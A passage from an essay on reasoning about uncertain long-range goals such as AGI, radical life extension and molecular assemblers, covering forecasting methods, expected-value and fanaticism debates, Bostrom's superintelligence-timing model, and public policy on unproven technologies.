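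Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first year, based on how long comparable projects had taken. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and noted that a famous unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. He considered all his comparisons weak and settled on roughly 1/300. If the first-year chance is 1/*X*, his preferred version of the method gives 1/(*X* + *N*) after *N* years of failure, so 64 years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. This gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

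Counting calendar years ignores the growth of the field. When Davidson counted researchers' years of work instead, his estimate for 2036 rose to 8%, and when he counted computing power, it rose to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly. He combined the three methods and gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. His central estimates were 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%).

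Past failure has little influence on these results. If we count only calendar years, it raises the chance that AGI is impossible from 10% to about 12%. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, even before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson's forecast for 2036 can't be scored yet, but his figure for 2100 already looks much too low. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Most of the gap arises because Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. If we count only calendar years, the five failures from 2021 to 2025 reduce the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/369. Yet AI improved so much in those years that by late 2026 it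 was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The method is a reasonable place to start when people know little about a technology. It might still be useful for assemblers, where direct evidence is scarce, though someone would first have to estimate how much serious effort has gone into them.

### How AGI would change the other odds

Progress towards one goal can also change the odds of another. If AGI would help researchers to extend life, the chance of life extension is

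P(life extension) = P(AGI) × P(life extension, if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(life extension, if no AGI)

Suppose that radical life extension has a 20% chance this century without AGI and a 50% chance with it. If AGI has a 50% chance, life extension has a 35% chance overall. Raising the chance of AGI to 90% raises the chance of life extension to 47%, although nothing has changed in biology. Even certainty about AGI would raise it only to 50%, so people who are confident about AGI still need separate reasons to be confident about life extension.

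The 50% has to allow for the possibility that AGI arrives too late in the century to help, that it causes a disaster, or that the goal cannot be reached at all, even by the best AI researcher imaginable.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether superintelligence would lead to life extension. Bostrom assumes that it would bring rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so launching superintelligence would increase their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

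### Amodei's forecast of a 150-year life

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known argument for a strong link in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024:

1. Powerful AI will amount to millions of researchers, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
2. Most progress in biology follows from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the main shortage is of people clever enough to make them.
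3. So powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.
4. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75.
5. So another century's worth of progress could double it again, to 150.

Amodei supports the claim about discoveries with the example of CRISPR, which biologists knew about in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a general tool. This delay is good evidence that cleverer researchers would speed up biology.

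The extrapolation to 150 is much weaker. Much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, and that gain can't be repeated. Halving the risk of death at every age adds only about eight years, so adding 75 would require more than nine halvings, or cutting the risk to about 1/660 of its present level. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, but he still relies on the trend, arguing that smooth trends often combine very different advances.

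He also cites drugs that extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. If people gained proportionally as much as Gkioni and colleagues' mice did on two drugs, someone who would have lived to 80 would live to about 105. Living to 150 would require a far larger gain than any drug has yet produced in a mammal.

### Trials, biology and factories

Amodei's essay lists several limits on what intelligence can do, including the time cells and animals take to grow and the shortage of good data. He doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year. He is more optimistic about clinical trials, which he argues are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the benefit was so clear.

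Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, replied to a similar remark by Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She separates a trial's chance of success from its length. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, shows the difference. Experiments in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of the final, largest trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet because fractures are rare, each of these trials needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two such drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo regards ageing as the extreme case, since a trial may have to follow people for decades.

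Each of them is right about a different kind of treatment. Vaccine trials were quick partly because COVID infections were common, and a trial of a drug that greatly reduced deaths among the old could be quick too. Teslo's point holds for treatments that help only modestly or must begin in middle age. Even a clear early fall in deaths would not show that people could reach 150, which is why Amodei concedes that doctors might double the human lifespan without knowing it at first.

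The length of clinical trials also limits how much AI can speed up a single drug. In a policy paper, OpenAI puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years of clinical development. If AI eliminated all the work before trials, the whole process would be less than twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would require completing the whole process in about 15 months. AI could work on many drugs at once, but longevity escape velocity needs successive generations of treatments, each with its own trials.

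Biology also limits the data AI can learn from. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that programs that predict protein shapes were trained on structures biologists had already worked out. Cancer researchers have no comparable collection, and some of the data they need will accumulate only as fast as people age.

The dispute became more heated in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the head of the drug company also objected. Even if Amodei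 is right, these cures would fall far short of doubling lifespan. If cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's caused half of all deaths at every age, curing all three would add about eight years.

After approval, companies still have to make and deliver a treatment. Despite his assumption about superintelligence, Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. If clinics could give a rejuvenation treatment to 50 million people a year, treating a billion would take 20 years.

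Physical work limits progress on assemblers as well. An AI might design a thousand new tool molecules in a day, but chemists would still have to make them and test them under a microscope.

These delays weaken the link between AGI and the other goals most when the target date is near. Suppose AGI would raise the chance of radical life extension by 2045 only from 5% to 8%, because most treatments would still be in trials. If the chance of AGI then rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of life extension would rise only from 6.5% to 7.7%.

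## Choosing how much to invest in a goal that may be unreachable

A funder or a young scientist has to decide how much to spend on these goals before anyone knows whether people can reach them. The usual starting point is expected value: multiply what success would be worth by its chance, then subtract the cost. Suppose a goal would be worth 100 units, a research programme costs 20, and there is a 10% chance that the goal is reachable. Suppose also that the programme succeeds whenever the goal is reachable. Committing to the whole programme then yields

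0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

so the funder loses 10 on average. The programme would pay for itself only if the chance were above 20%. But doing nothing is not the only alternative.

### Paying to find out

Suppose a perfect test of whether the goal is reachable costs 1. There is a one-in-ten chance that the result is positive, in which case the funder runs the programme and gains 80. Otherwise the funder stops. The expected gain is 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 7, which beats both committing at once and doing nothing. The value of information is how much answering a question first is expected to improve a decision. Here it is 8, the expected gain before subtracting the cost of the test, so the funder should pay up to 8 for the test.

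Real tests make mistakes. Suppose 90% of reachable goals pass the test, but so do 20% of unreachable ones. Out of 1,000 goals like this one, 100 are reachable and 900 are not, so 90 reachable goals and 180 unreachable ones pass. Although only a third of the goals that pass are reachable, the programme is still justified after a pass because its average gain is 100/3 − 20, or about 13.3. Since 27% of goals pass, the expected gain is 0.27 × 13.3 − 1, or about 2.6.

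Reducing false hopes would help more than reducing missed opportunities. If only 10% of unreachable goals passed the test, the expected gain would rise to 4.4, compared with only 3.4 if every reachable goal passed. When success is unlikely, most candidate goals are unreachable, so a test's value depends mainly on how reliably it rejects them.

A test is also worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. If the goal had a 1% chance of being reachable, even the perfect test would cost more than it was worth. If the goal had a 70% chance, failing the imperfect test would lower that to 23%, but the funder would still go ahead, so there would be no reason to pay for the test.

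Funders who follow this advice will usually lose money. Even with the perfect test, the funder pays 1 and gets nothing back in nine projects out of ten. The essay *Expected Utility Maximization* defends the fact that the theory can recommend options that will predictably lose. A foundation that judged its staff by how many of their projects succeeded would discourage them from paying for such tests.

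### Spending in stages

*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models research as a series of decisions, where the funder can stop or continue whenever new information arrives. A programme may therefore be worth starting even if it looks like a bad investment as a whole.

Suppose a programme worth 100 if it succeeds has two parts, and both must work. One costs 2 and has a 20% chance of working, and the other costs 18 and has a 50% chance. Together they cost 20 and have a 10% chance of success. A funder who starts with the expensive part loses 9 on average. Starting with the cheap part gives an expected gain of 4.4, because four times out of five the funder stops after spending only 2. In general, the best order starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure.

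A programme on molecular nanotechnology would therefore do better to start by trying CBN's carbon reactions at room temperature, or by building a second layer of atoms on top of the first, than by designing a desktop factory. Those experiments would be cheaper and more informative. Life extension research is harder to arrange this way, because ethics and safety require researchers to do other experiments before trials in people, which are expensive and often fail.

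Funders should also decide in advance what would make them stop. Money already spent can't be recovered, so a funder who has spent 15 of the 20 units should weigh only the remaining 5 against the chance of success. A 6% chance is enough to justify continuing. This reasoning is correct, but it makes a programme harder to stop the longer it runs, especially if its managers keep underestimating the remaining cost. As with the letter in the desk, a long run of failures can also make success at the next step more likely even as the chance of ever succeeding falls, so feeling close to success is a poor guide to whether to continue.

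Tying the decision to a result is better. CBN's success rates for placing carbon, 84% to 97% per step, are too low to build large structures without error correction. A funder might agree to stop if, within five years, no tool exceeded 99% and nobody had found a practical way to repair mistakes.

Work that is useful even if the main goal fails is a safer investment. If the original programme also produced by-products worth 12, its expected value would rise from −10 to 2. ER-100, for example, might save people's sight even if reprogramming never lengthens anyone's life. But the funder should ask whether spending the same money directly on eye disease would do more good. Researchers may also shift their effort to the by-products because they are easier to deliver.

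### Tiny chances of vast gains

Expected value multiplies a prize's worth by the chance of winning it, which has the troubling consequence that a large enough prize can justify any sacrifice, however unlikely success is. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and claims he can use magical powers to reward him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up.

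Some advocates of the three goals could make similar offers. If assemblers would let trillions of people live in comfort, a donor might feel obliged to support any scheme with the slightest chance of building assemblers. This reasoning relies on fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a sure moderate gain.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. It is hard to decide what counts as very small, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man of that time would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, and Monton one in 2 quadrillion. The probability that the mugger will deliver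 what he offers is lower than all three thresholds.

Ignoring every risk below a fixed cut-off causes trouble when people take small risks repeatedly. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, so the risk for a single mile is about one in 500 million. Someone who ignored risks of that size could decide at the start of every mile not to wear a belt, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%. The essay recommends judging repeated risks together. The same reasoning applies to donations. A $100 gift to ageing research has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, but donors can ask whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

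Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest another reply. Pascal notices the tiny chance of a reward for giving up the wallet, but his other choices may carry similar chances that he hasn't noticed. If so, he can disregard the one the mugger points out. This reply works well against a stranger with no evidence, but less well against CBN, whose experiments make its research more likely than an arbitrary use of the same money to lead to assemblers.

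Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of the argument, describes this project as "probably physically impossible". One of Wilkinson's arguments for choosing such long shots runs:

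1. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% is better than saving one life for certain.
2. In general, a large enough increase in the number of lives makes up for a reduction of one part in a million in the chance of success.
3. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
4. So, after enough such trades, a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives is better than saving one life for certain.

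About 35 million trades would reduce the chance to one in a quadrillion. Rejecting the conclusion requires holding that, at some point, no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for a minute loss of probability. Wilkinson grants that this may seem easy to accept, and relies more on other arguments. One concerns people who avoid fanaticism by giving less weight to each extra life as the total grows. For them, the right choice today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although nobody can now affect those lives.

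*In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) answers that many of these problems affect only some alternatives to fanaticism. Barrett favours ignoring tiny chances that a choice will *make a difference*, rather than outcomes that are themselves very unlikely. Suppose a research project has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing a wonderful future, which has a 1% chance of happening anyway. Barrett's rule ignores the chance that the project will bring that future about, even though the future itself is too likely to ignore. The rule also leaves people in ancient Egypt out of the comparison, since today's choices make no difference to them. It would be too strict if donors applied it to every $100 separately, so it too has to let them judge donations together.

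Barrett also points out that fanatics face their own paradoxes. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and create 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the game seems better than any result it could produce. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, conclude that both accepting and rejecting long shots of this kind have serious drawbacks.

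This dispute doesn't affect whether to fund any of the three goals that has at least a 1% chance of success. Such a chance is far above every cut-off in the list, so ordinary expected value is enough to decide. The dispute matters when someone defends a project with a one in a billion chance by appealing to the size of the prize. That figure is usually a guess. If the donor's evidence cannot distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, the expected value could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

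### When no probability is credible

Sometimes people cannot agree on even a rough probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to the standard theory of rational choice. Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-range policy, looks for plans that do tolerably well under every plausible answer. Analysts proceed roughly as follows:

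1. List the possible plans and the facts that nobody can predict.
2. Calculate how each plan would turn out under many combinations of those facts.
3. Find the combinations in which the most promising plan does badly.
4. Change the plan to cope with them, and repeat.

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best choice would have been. The table gives average results for the earlier example, with the imperfect test.

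| Plan | If the goal is reachable | If it is unreachable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | +80 | −20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Test first | +71 | −5 | 9 |

Testing first has the smallest maximum regret, which can be calculated without knowing the probability of success. However, choosing by regret is dangerous when the prize is huge. If the goal were worth 1,000, testing first would have a maximum regret of 99, because the test misses a tenth of reachable goals, while committing at once would still have a maximum regret of 20. Minimizing maximum regret would then mean committing at once even if the goal were almost certainly unreachable, which is more extreme than anything maximizing expected value would ever require.

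Checking a range of probabilities is safer than relying on a single estimate. With a prize of 100, testing first has the highest expected value whenever the chance that the goal is reachable is between about 7% and 62%. Two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 50% can therefore agree to test first without settling their disagreement.

### Savings, careers and cryonics

An individual has fewer chances than a foundation. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. A foundation that backs 1,000 independent projects, each with a 1% chance, is almost certain to have at least one success. A scientist who spends five years on each such project can attempt about eight in a career, which gives about an 8% chance of at least one success.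 Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for their luck to average out. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life, but not for moral choices.

A foundation can spread its money across many projects, so it can sensibly fund one that would be a rash choice as someone's whole career. This advantage disappears if the projects all depend on the same doubtful goal, because they would all fail if it proved unreachable. A scientist can reduce the risk by learning skills that other employers want. Someone drawn to molecular assemblers could train in surface chemistry, which is also useful for making catalysts and computer chips, and could spend a summer in a laboratory before starting a five-year doctorate.

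Saving for a very long life costs less than people might expect. Someone who retires at 65, spends $40,000 a year and earns 3% a year above inflation needs about $780,000 to last until 95, and about $1.33 million to last forever. Few people can save the extra $550,000, but they may not need to, because a treatment that kept them alive at 120 would probably also keep them fit enough to work. A lifetime annuity, which pays an income until death, also protects against outliving savings, though an insurer could go bankrupt if all its customers lived far longer than it had planned.

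The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Some people see no point in saving because they expect AGI to make everyone rich or kill everyone. If they are wrong and haven't saved, they may be poor for decades, which is worse than having given up some spending unnecessarily. For the same reason, it makes sense to exercise and avoid smoking, which benefit people whether or not anyone cures ageing.

Cryonics is a harder case. Cryonics companies store a person's body or head in liquid nitrogen after death, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Prices have ranged from about $28,000 to more than $200,000. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the procedure preserves what matters in the brain, a 30% chance that the company keeps the body frozen for long enough, a 10% chance that anyone develops a way to repair the brain, and a 50% chance that they choose to use it. Multiplying these guesses gives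 a 0.75% chance of revival.

A 0.75% chance of revival is well above Buffon's cut-off, so it is too large to dismiss outright. If revival led to 50 more years of life, the expected gain would be about four and a half months; if it led to 1,000 years, the gain would be seven and a half years. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether radical life extension is also reachable and on how much the person values very distant years.

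Many cryonics customers pay through life insurance, which lets them spread the cost and cancel if they change their minds. They can also use new evidence to decide whether to keep paying. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, then transplanted them into rats, and the kidneys worked. A similar result with a large animal's brain would considerably raise the odds of revival. Proof that freezing destroys the connections between brain cells would be a good reason to cancel.

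### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Hopes of life extension can also affect how much danger people should accept from AI. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting has a price. But waiting also gives researchers time to make the AI safer. To find the best compromise, Bostrom assumes that the chance of the launch killing everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. If people's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, the wait that maximises average remaining life is

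*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 remaining years give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The table also shows the formulas' results for cases in which even a superintelligence may be unable to achieve rejuvenation.

| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Best wait, if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
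|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 9 years |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 12 years |
| 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% | 22 years |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 20 years |
| 40 years for certain | 0% | For ever |

The model values 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years, so a 10% chance of rejuvenation justifies a 77% risk of killing everyone alive. Pascal's mugging also relies on a large payoff to outweigh a small chance of getting it, though the odds are much longer.

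Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, so he also develops versions of the model that give distant years less weight. Discounting future years at 3% a year, one of the rates in the paper, reduces the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44% if rejuvenation is certain. If rejuvenation has only a 10% chance, the limit falls from 77% to about 7%. Whether radical life extension is reachable therefore still matters to someone who accepts the model, especially if they care less about the distant future. Expecting superintelligence to make life much better as well as longer would raise the limits again.

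More detailed versions assume that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. They often recommend developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best time also differs between people, since those who are old or ill have less time to wait.

Progress on ageing without superintelligence would strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then do people less harm than waiting ten years does at present death rates. So anyone who wants more time for AI safety has a reason to support research on ageing, provided it has a good chance of working soon.

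In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the model counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all future generations, and that it leaves out much of what people want, including their concern for those who will live after them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the paper he is criticizing never mentions.

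Bostrom has replied that the paper examines one ethical view in isolation and does not present it as the right one overall. This answers the objection that he ignored future generations, but not the objection about consent, which matters even if only living people count. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, a person who would rather live out an ordinary life cannot opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The launch may also suit the people in charge of it better than everyone else. In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept a higher one.

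## Disputes over public planning for unproven technologies

Governments make decisions about these technologies for people who cannot opt out. They may have no laws ready if they ignore a technology that later works, but preparing for one that never arrives wastes time and money that could have gone to existing problems. Philosophers disagree about how much attention unproven technologies deserve, and public bodies have had to act without an agreed answer.

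### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to a common way of writing about the future. A writer begins by supposing that something might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands action now, by which point the "if" has disappeared. Nordmann's examples cover all three goals. Molecular manufacturing might arrive in 20 to 50 years, so we must prepare for global abundance. Nobody can rule out human-level AI by 2050, so we must consider its effects. The example about ageing goes furthest:

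1. If doctors could make people immortal, refusing to do so might amount to murder.
2. So anyone who doubts that research will soon achieve this is complicit in murder.

Withholding a treatment that exists is very different from doubting that one will exist, so the conclusion does not follow.

Nordmann's main complaint is that debates over unproven technologies waste ethical concern, which he calls a scarce resource. He wants ethicists to focus on technologies that already affect people, such as brain electrodes that relieve tremors but can also change a patient's mood. He contrasts the debates over unproven technologies with the one over global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* adds that when bioethics began in the 1960s, the medical practices it studied had long existed.

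His advice has worked well for life extension. Nearly 20 years later, nobody has shown that a treatment slows ageing in people, so any laws about sharing a cure would have gone unused. Waiting would also have been fairly safe. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so if all deaths stopped, the population after ten years would be only about 8% larger than otherwise. Governments would have some time to change pensions and housing policy.

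The advice looks worse when applied to AI. Bostrom had claimed only that a forecast of no human-level AI by 2050 could well be wrong, but Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is now 2050.

### Small chances and large stakes

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that attention should depend on what is at stake as well as on what is likely. As King, Whitaker and Jones summarise her argument in *Speculative Ethics*, some unlikely developments could do great good or great harm, and people can work out which to pursue and which to avoid only by thinking about developments that may never happen. If ethicists wait until a technology exists, she argues, scientists will have developed it without their guidance.

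Roache gives the example of a child lost in a cave. Rescuers will search even if they probably won't find the child alive. King and colleagues answer by adding more children in other caves, some of them much easier to reach. If there are too few rescuers to search every cave, it is reasonable to start where the chances are best. They accept that remote possibilities deserve some attention, but think that present and imminent problems should usually come first.

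Neither side says enough about whether the thinking has to happen now. Suppose a development has a probability *p* and would do harm *H*. If preparing now would prevent a share *a* of that harm, and preparing later would prevent a share *b*, the benefit of starting now is

*p* × *H* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and preparation would prevent 10% of that harm if it started now but only 4% if it started later. Starting now would then prevent 3 more units of expected harm than waiting. But if later preparation would work just as well, starting now has no advantage, however large the harm. A person can therefore reasonably postpone planning for very long lives but not for AGI, which could spread through an economy much faster.

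The history of AI therefore supports Roache's view, since even someone who gave human-level AI a small chance in 2007 had reason to think about it. But it also shows that preparing well is hard. Few people then expected the leading systems to be neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, so some early proposals suited a different kind of machine.

Preparation can be useful even when the forecasts behind it are wrong. The Human Genome Project devoted 5% of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, suggested that by 2010 doctors might be prescribing preventive drugs based on patients' genes. This proved far too optimistic, but King and colleagues credit the project's early work with helping to produce suitable guidelines and laws.

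### Visions as evidence about the present

In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher who heads the German parliament's technology assessment office, agrees with Nordmann that many visions of the future are largely fiction. But he argues against ignoring them, because they influence what scientists study, what the public fears and what governments fund. People can therefore examine a vision as evidence about the present by asking who produced it, for what purpose, and which parts rest on knowledge and which on guesses or values. Elsewhere Grunwald concludes that this work is worth doing but is not applied ethics, since it cannot establish what anyone should do about a technology that may never exist.

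Grunwald's main example is Drexler's assembler. Although nobody had built one, the idea helped to inspire public funding for nanotechnology and provoked fears of machines that copy themselves out of control. Grunwald goes too far in treating Smalley's 2001 article as proof that assemblers are not feasible, but his point about the idea's influence does not depend on whether they are.

An unrealised vision can also be very expensive. West Germany spent about seven billion marks on a reactor at Kalkar that was supposed to help provide almost unlimited nuclear energy. Builders finished it, but public support for nuclear power had collapsed, especially after the Chernobyl disaster, and the reactor never produced electricity.

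*Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) develops Grunwald's approach further. The approach is good at explaining why a government funds something but much less helpful in deciding whether it should. An official who knows that a company promotes assemblers to attract investors still needs an experiment to find out whether the company's next chemical reaction will work.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

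In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that affects all three positions. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive.

Governments can sometimes restrict a technology after it is in wide use, though with difficulty, as they did with CFCs. Companies began using these chemicals in refrigerators around 1930 because they seemed safe. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. By then a large industry relied on them, and governments did not agree on international cuts until 1987.

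Suppose a safeguard against a possible problem costs 10 units now, while fixing the problem later would cost 60. If the chance that the problem is real is *p*, waiting costs 60*p* on average, so acting now is cheaper when *p* is above 10/60, or about 17%. If the problem could never be fixed and would do 200 units of damage, the threshold would fall to 5%. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, which limits the harm from a wrong guess.

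The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes a related problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little carries its own risks. An early rule might fail to prevent harm or needlessly prevent useful work.

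Collingridge worried that delay would let technologies become entrenched, whereas the evidence dilemma would arise even if AI systems remained easy to change, because a new model might do serious harm before researchers had finished studying the previous one. Collingridge's assumption that early control is easy is also doubtful for AI, because competing companies and countries may refuse to slow down.

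Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives reasons why clear evidence of the most extreme risks may never arrive in advance. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, so nobody learns whether it was right. And people who think of a detailed route may sensibly keep it secret. These are good reasons not to demand complete proof, but they would also protect a mistaken warning from criticism. Governments therefore need evidence about less extreme problems, such as results from tests of whether AI systems disobey instructions.

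### Who would pay to test assemblers

The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. The programme did not set out to build assemblers, although the title of a 1999 government brochure, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, sounds much like Drexler's proposal.

Drexler and his supporters regard this as a betrayal. According to Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, the trouble began in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* about the dangers of advanced nanotechnology. By this account, Smalley, the programme's leading scientific spokesman, feared that such warnings would threaten its funding and tried to dismiss them by arguing that assemblers were impossible. The institute also reports that none of about two dozen talks at the programme's 2003 conference discussed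 molecular nanotechnology, and that none of the programme's billions of dollars went directly to the field. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), also sympathetic to Drexler, reports that supporters of the policy used Smalley's article to defend it.

The programme had a reasonable case too. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, money spent on assemblers would be wasted. Federal agencies also award much of their research money through peer review of competing proposals, and Drexler's supporters had few experiments to propose. In 2005 Moriarty was still asking them to specify a reaction that someone could try. The programme did fund better microscopes and research on self-assembling molecules, and Foresight accepts that some of this work would help build assemblers.

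Congress passed a law in late 2003 that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. The law called for a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly" rather than of assemblers. The National Research Council's panel considered Drexler's ideas anyway and in 2006 recommended experiments. Congress had closed its own office for examining such disputes, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Germany's parliament still has one. Grunwald explains in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026) that his office gives members several options, with arguments for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. An office like that might have separated the question of whether to build assemblers from the question of whether to test a few reactions, which would cost much less.

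A British research council did fund tests. In 2007 it brought scientists together under Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's designs, to devise projects on assembling matter under computer control. In 2008 it funded Moriarty's experiments on mechanosynthesis. The grant was less than 0.1% of the sum Congress had authorised, so the American programme could have run similar tests without giving up much else.

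American agencies later funded work closer to Drexler's goal. DARPA, the defence research agency, funded research on making tiny structures with microscope tips, including work by Zyvex, a Texas company whose founder had set out to build an assembler. The Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and then funded several projects, partly in the hope of better filters and catalysts. These grants paid for particular tools and materials rather than a desktop factory, so they did not commit the government to Drexler's whole plan.

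In the United States, doubt led first to neglect and later to modest testing. The neglect still matters because a private company, CBN, controls the data from the most direct experiments. More early public funding might have produced results that any laboratory could check.

### Ageing as a target for medicine

Research on ageing has had public support for much longer. Congress created the National Institute on Aging in 1974. By 2023 its budget was more than $4 billion a year, but most of the money went to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, and only a small part to the basic biology of ageing. That part funds the Interventions Testing Program, which tests drugs in mice. The program is a good example of doubt leading to testing, and it uses a tiny fraction of the institute's budget.

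The US health agency ARPA-H has since started a programme to find measurements that can show within a few years whether a treatment keeps people healthy for longer. If it succeeds, trials of ageing drugs could become much faster, though the measurements would be open to the same doubts as ageing clocks.

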